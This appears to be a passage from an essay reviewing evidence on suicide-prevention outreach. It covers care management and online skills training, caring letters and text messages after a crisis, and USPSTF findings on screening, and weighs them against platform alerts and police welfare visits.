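Gregory Simon, whose team built several of the prediction models described earlier, led a randomised trial of outreach at four American health systems. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan. The researchers used routine depression questionnaires to find adults who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm. They assigned these patients to groups automatically, under a waiver of consent, before offering two of the groups new outreach. Like people flagged by a platform, the patients in those two groups received a message they had not asked for.

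One group was offered care management, in which staff regularly checked patients' risk, mostly through online messages, and reported it to their clinicians. Another was offered online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle with overwhelming emotions. The skills included paced breathing and noticing an emotion without acting on it, and a coach sent encouraging messages. Both programmes lasted up to a year. The third group continued its usual care.

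Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, reported the results for 18,644 patients.

| Group | Patients | Actively took part | Harmed themselves within 18 months | Risk relative to usual care (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | not applicable | 162 | 1 |
| Care management | 6,230 | 31% | 172 | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
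| Skills training | 6,227 | 39% | 206 | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

Care management made no detectable difference. Skills training came with 29% more self-harm, or about seven extra cases for every 1,000 patients offered it. The lower end of the confidence interval is barely above 1 (no effect), and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only severe self-harm or used a broader definition. The harm may therefore be smaller than estimated, or even due to chance, but a large benefit is very unlikely.

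Nobody knows why the course might have done harm. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that, in both groups that received an offer, patients who declined had the lowest risk and those who started but quit within three months had the highest. Perhaps people who tried the exercises without benefit felt that even help had failed them. But patients were not randomly assigned to quit, and those who were getting worse may have been more likely both to try the course and to drop it. Simon concluded that a team should stop contacting a patient who finds the contact unhelpful, but it is hard to see how police visits could follow that rule.

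Psychiatric News (2022) reports that Simon's team concluded only that these two low-intensity programmes added nothing to the care patients already had, not that looking for people at risk is pointless. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022), a summary by a national suicide-prevention centre, notes that few patients engaged with the programmes and that all of them could already see a mental-health specialist. The same message might do more for a social-network user with no doctor, but it might also do more harm, since nobody would notice if that user got worse. The trial is a good reason for platforms to test coping exercises before showing them to users, though platforms tend to assume the exercises are harmless.

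### Letters and text messages after a crisis

The most encouraging result on suicide deaths comes from work that Jerome Motto, an American psychiatrist, began in the 1970s. He tested sending letters to former psychiatric patients who had refused further treatment or dropped out of it. The letters expressed concern and did not ask patients to come back or do anything else. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* reports that Motto and a colleague, Bostrom, found significantly fewer suicides among the patients who received them. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp and colleagues, lists such letters among the few strategies shown to prevent suicide deaths.

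Later trials have been less impressive. Penn State's review of the programmes that grew out of Motto's work describes mixed results, with some benefits fading once the contact stopped. The largest recent test, *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, involved 102,709 veterans who had contacted a crisis line. The letters were not associated with fewer suicide attempts, whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed them, but veterans who got them used more inpatient and outpatient mental-health care.

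*Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* reports an Australian trial of text messages among 804 people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. Over two years, the group that received texts returned to hospital for self-harm 22% less often, or 123 fewer times. But the share who returned at least once was similar, at 24% with the texts and 25% without. The messages seem to have reduced repeat visits by the same people but not first relapses. All four suicides occurred in the group without texts, but if the groups were of equal size, chance alone would put four deaths into the same group one time in eight.

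Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, pooled 23 trials that counted new attempts among adults who had already made one. Brief therapy or follow-up contact lowered the odds of another attempt by 28%. When the team corrected for small trials that may have gone unpublished because they failed, the reduction shrank to 16% and was no longer statistically significant, though the team thinks the correction is unreliable when trials differ this much. Most of the interventions involved several sessions of therapy. Of the 11 trials that relied on phone calls, cards or letters, the review lists three as effective, and one of those worked only when the call came one month after discharge, not three. *Interventions for People Who Have Attempted Suicide and Their Family Members*, a RAND review, also found fewer repeat attempts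 after such aftercare, and weaker evidence of fewer deaths.

These results may not apply to people flagged online. *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* cites the letters in support of sending a helpline number by private message to Twitter users whose posts suggest serious risk, which would cost almost nothing. But the letters went to former psychiatric patients, and a message from a platform may reach someone who was quoting a song. Homan's review excluded people who had only thought about suicide, and they would make up most of the people a platform flags.

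Even so, a mild message needs very little benefit to be worth sending. Suppose it does one thousandth as much harm as a suicide attempt and lowers the risk of an attempt by a sixth, roughly the corrected estimate from Homan's team. By the rule that Djulbegovic and colleagues propose, it is then worth sending to anyone whose risk is above 0.6%. A police visit that did ten times as much harm and worked equally well would be worth making only if the person's risk were above 6%, and no study has shown that police visits work as well as messages.

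Motto's patients also matter to the argument about consent, because they had refused help. The letters reached them without overriding that refusal, although supporters of forced visits often say such people leave no alternative. The letters also did better at preventing deaths than almost anything tried since. That doesn't prove a forced visit would have done worse, but a letter and a forced visit have little in common beyond the contact itself. One participant in *We don't talk about these things*, a study of Asian American veterans, had felt comfortable confiding in a crisis-line worker, and then the line sent police to his house.

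### Official advice on screening everybody

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of experts, considers whether screening people without symptoms leaves them better off before recommending it. USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) recommends screening all adults for depression but finds insufficient evidence on screening for suicide risk. USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* also finds insufficient evidence on screening young people for suicide risk. There is even less evidence for school software that scans teenagers' essays than for family doctors asking them about suicide.

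The panel found only one trial of screening for suicide risk, a two-week trial of 443 patients who had already screened positive for depression. Another 23 trials tested ways of preventing suicide among people at increased risk. In the 12 it could pool for suicide attempts, the odds of an attempt were 6% lower with the intervention, with a confidence interval from 27% lower to 22% higher. The panel listed needless referrals, labelling, anxiety and stigma as possible harms.

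Depression screening met the same standard because researchers had run 17 trials of it and because effective treatment exists for the people it identifies. This suggests that suicide screening could also meet the standard if researchers ran the trials and had useful help to offer the people it identified.

The panel's finding of "insufficient" leaves room for disagreement. The panel notes that 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary-care clinician in the previous year, which means many missed chances, and that the Department of Veterans Affairs recommends screening every veteran. Simon told Patient Care Online's *USPSTF* that the panel's finding "will likely meet objections". Asking about suicide may be worthwhile even without evidence from a trial because a doctor can listen to the answer, whereas a company that flags a post has no such conversation.

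### The person found in the middle of an attempt

Supporters of emergency escalation can accept all of this and argue that it doesn't address their case, which rests on people like the young man in Ghaziabad, whom officers found injured and unconscious eight minutes after Meta's alert. A trial that withheld help from half of such people would be unethical, and no trial is needed to know that an unconscious person is better off with an ambulance crew.

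Ordinary trials would also miss these rescues. Simon's trial recorded 45 deaths from self-harm among 18,644 people, or about 15 in each group. If a rescue service had saved three people in one group, the difference would have been indistinguishable from chance. Even REACH VET, with far more patients, couldn't have detected a 10% fall in deaths. Supporters are therefore right that the lack of a proven effect on deaths is weak evidence that rescues don't happen.

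The argument is strong for a person whose attempt has begun, but it doesn't extend to the other people police visit. On the hypothetical platform, reviewers reported 720 people who were in an emergency and about 5,000 who were not. Rescues may be too rare to show up in statistics, but they still have to be weighed against harms that may be just as hard to detect, such as someone losing a job or deciding not to confide in anyone.

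Companies should still count outcomes. Anonymous police totals would show how many visits reached somebody during an attempt, without withholding help from anyone. Companies could also run a trial of cases where reviewers disagree, randomly assigning each person a police visit or a phone call from a counsellor. If a company assigns posts to reviewers largely at random, it could also compare strict and lenient reviewers, as Emanuel and colleagues compared doctors in Pittsburgh. That comparison would need many thousands of cases and a health service willing to match the flagged people to hospital and death records.

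Counsellors have been answering calls to crisis lines for decades, yet *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found only two randomised trials. In one observational study it covers, 42% of the callers referred to health care followed up on the referral.

A rescue also doesn't end the danger. In the Australian trial, a quarter of the people who were treated in hospital for self-harm and received no text messages were back in hospital within two years. Someone the police bring to hospital during an attempt belongs to the group that Homan's trials studied, so the evidence for follow-up applies much better to them than to someone who wrote a worrying post. The officer in Uttar Pradesh who asked what would happen if somebody tried again a month later had no counsellor to send. A letter or a few text messages from the hospital would cost very little, and the person could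 ignore them.
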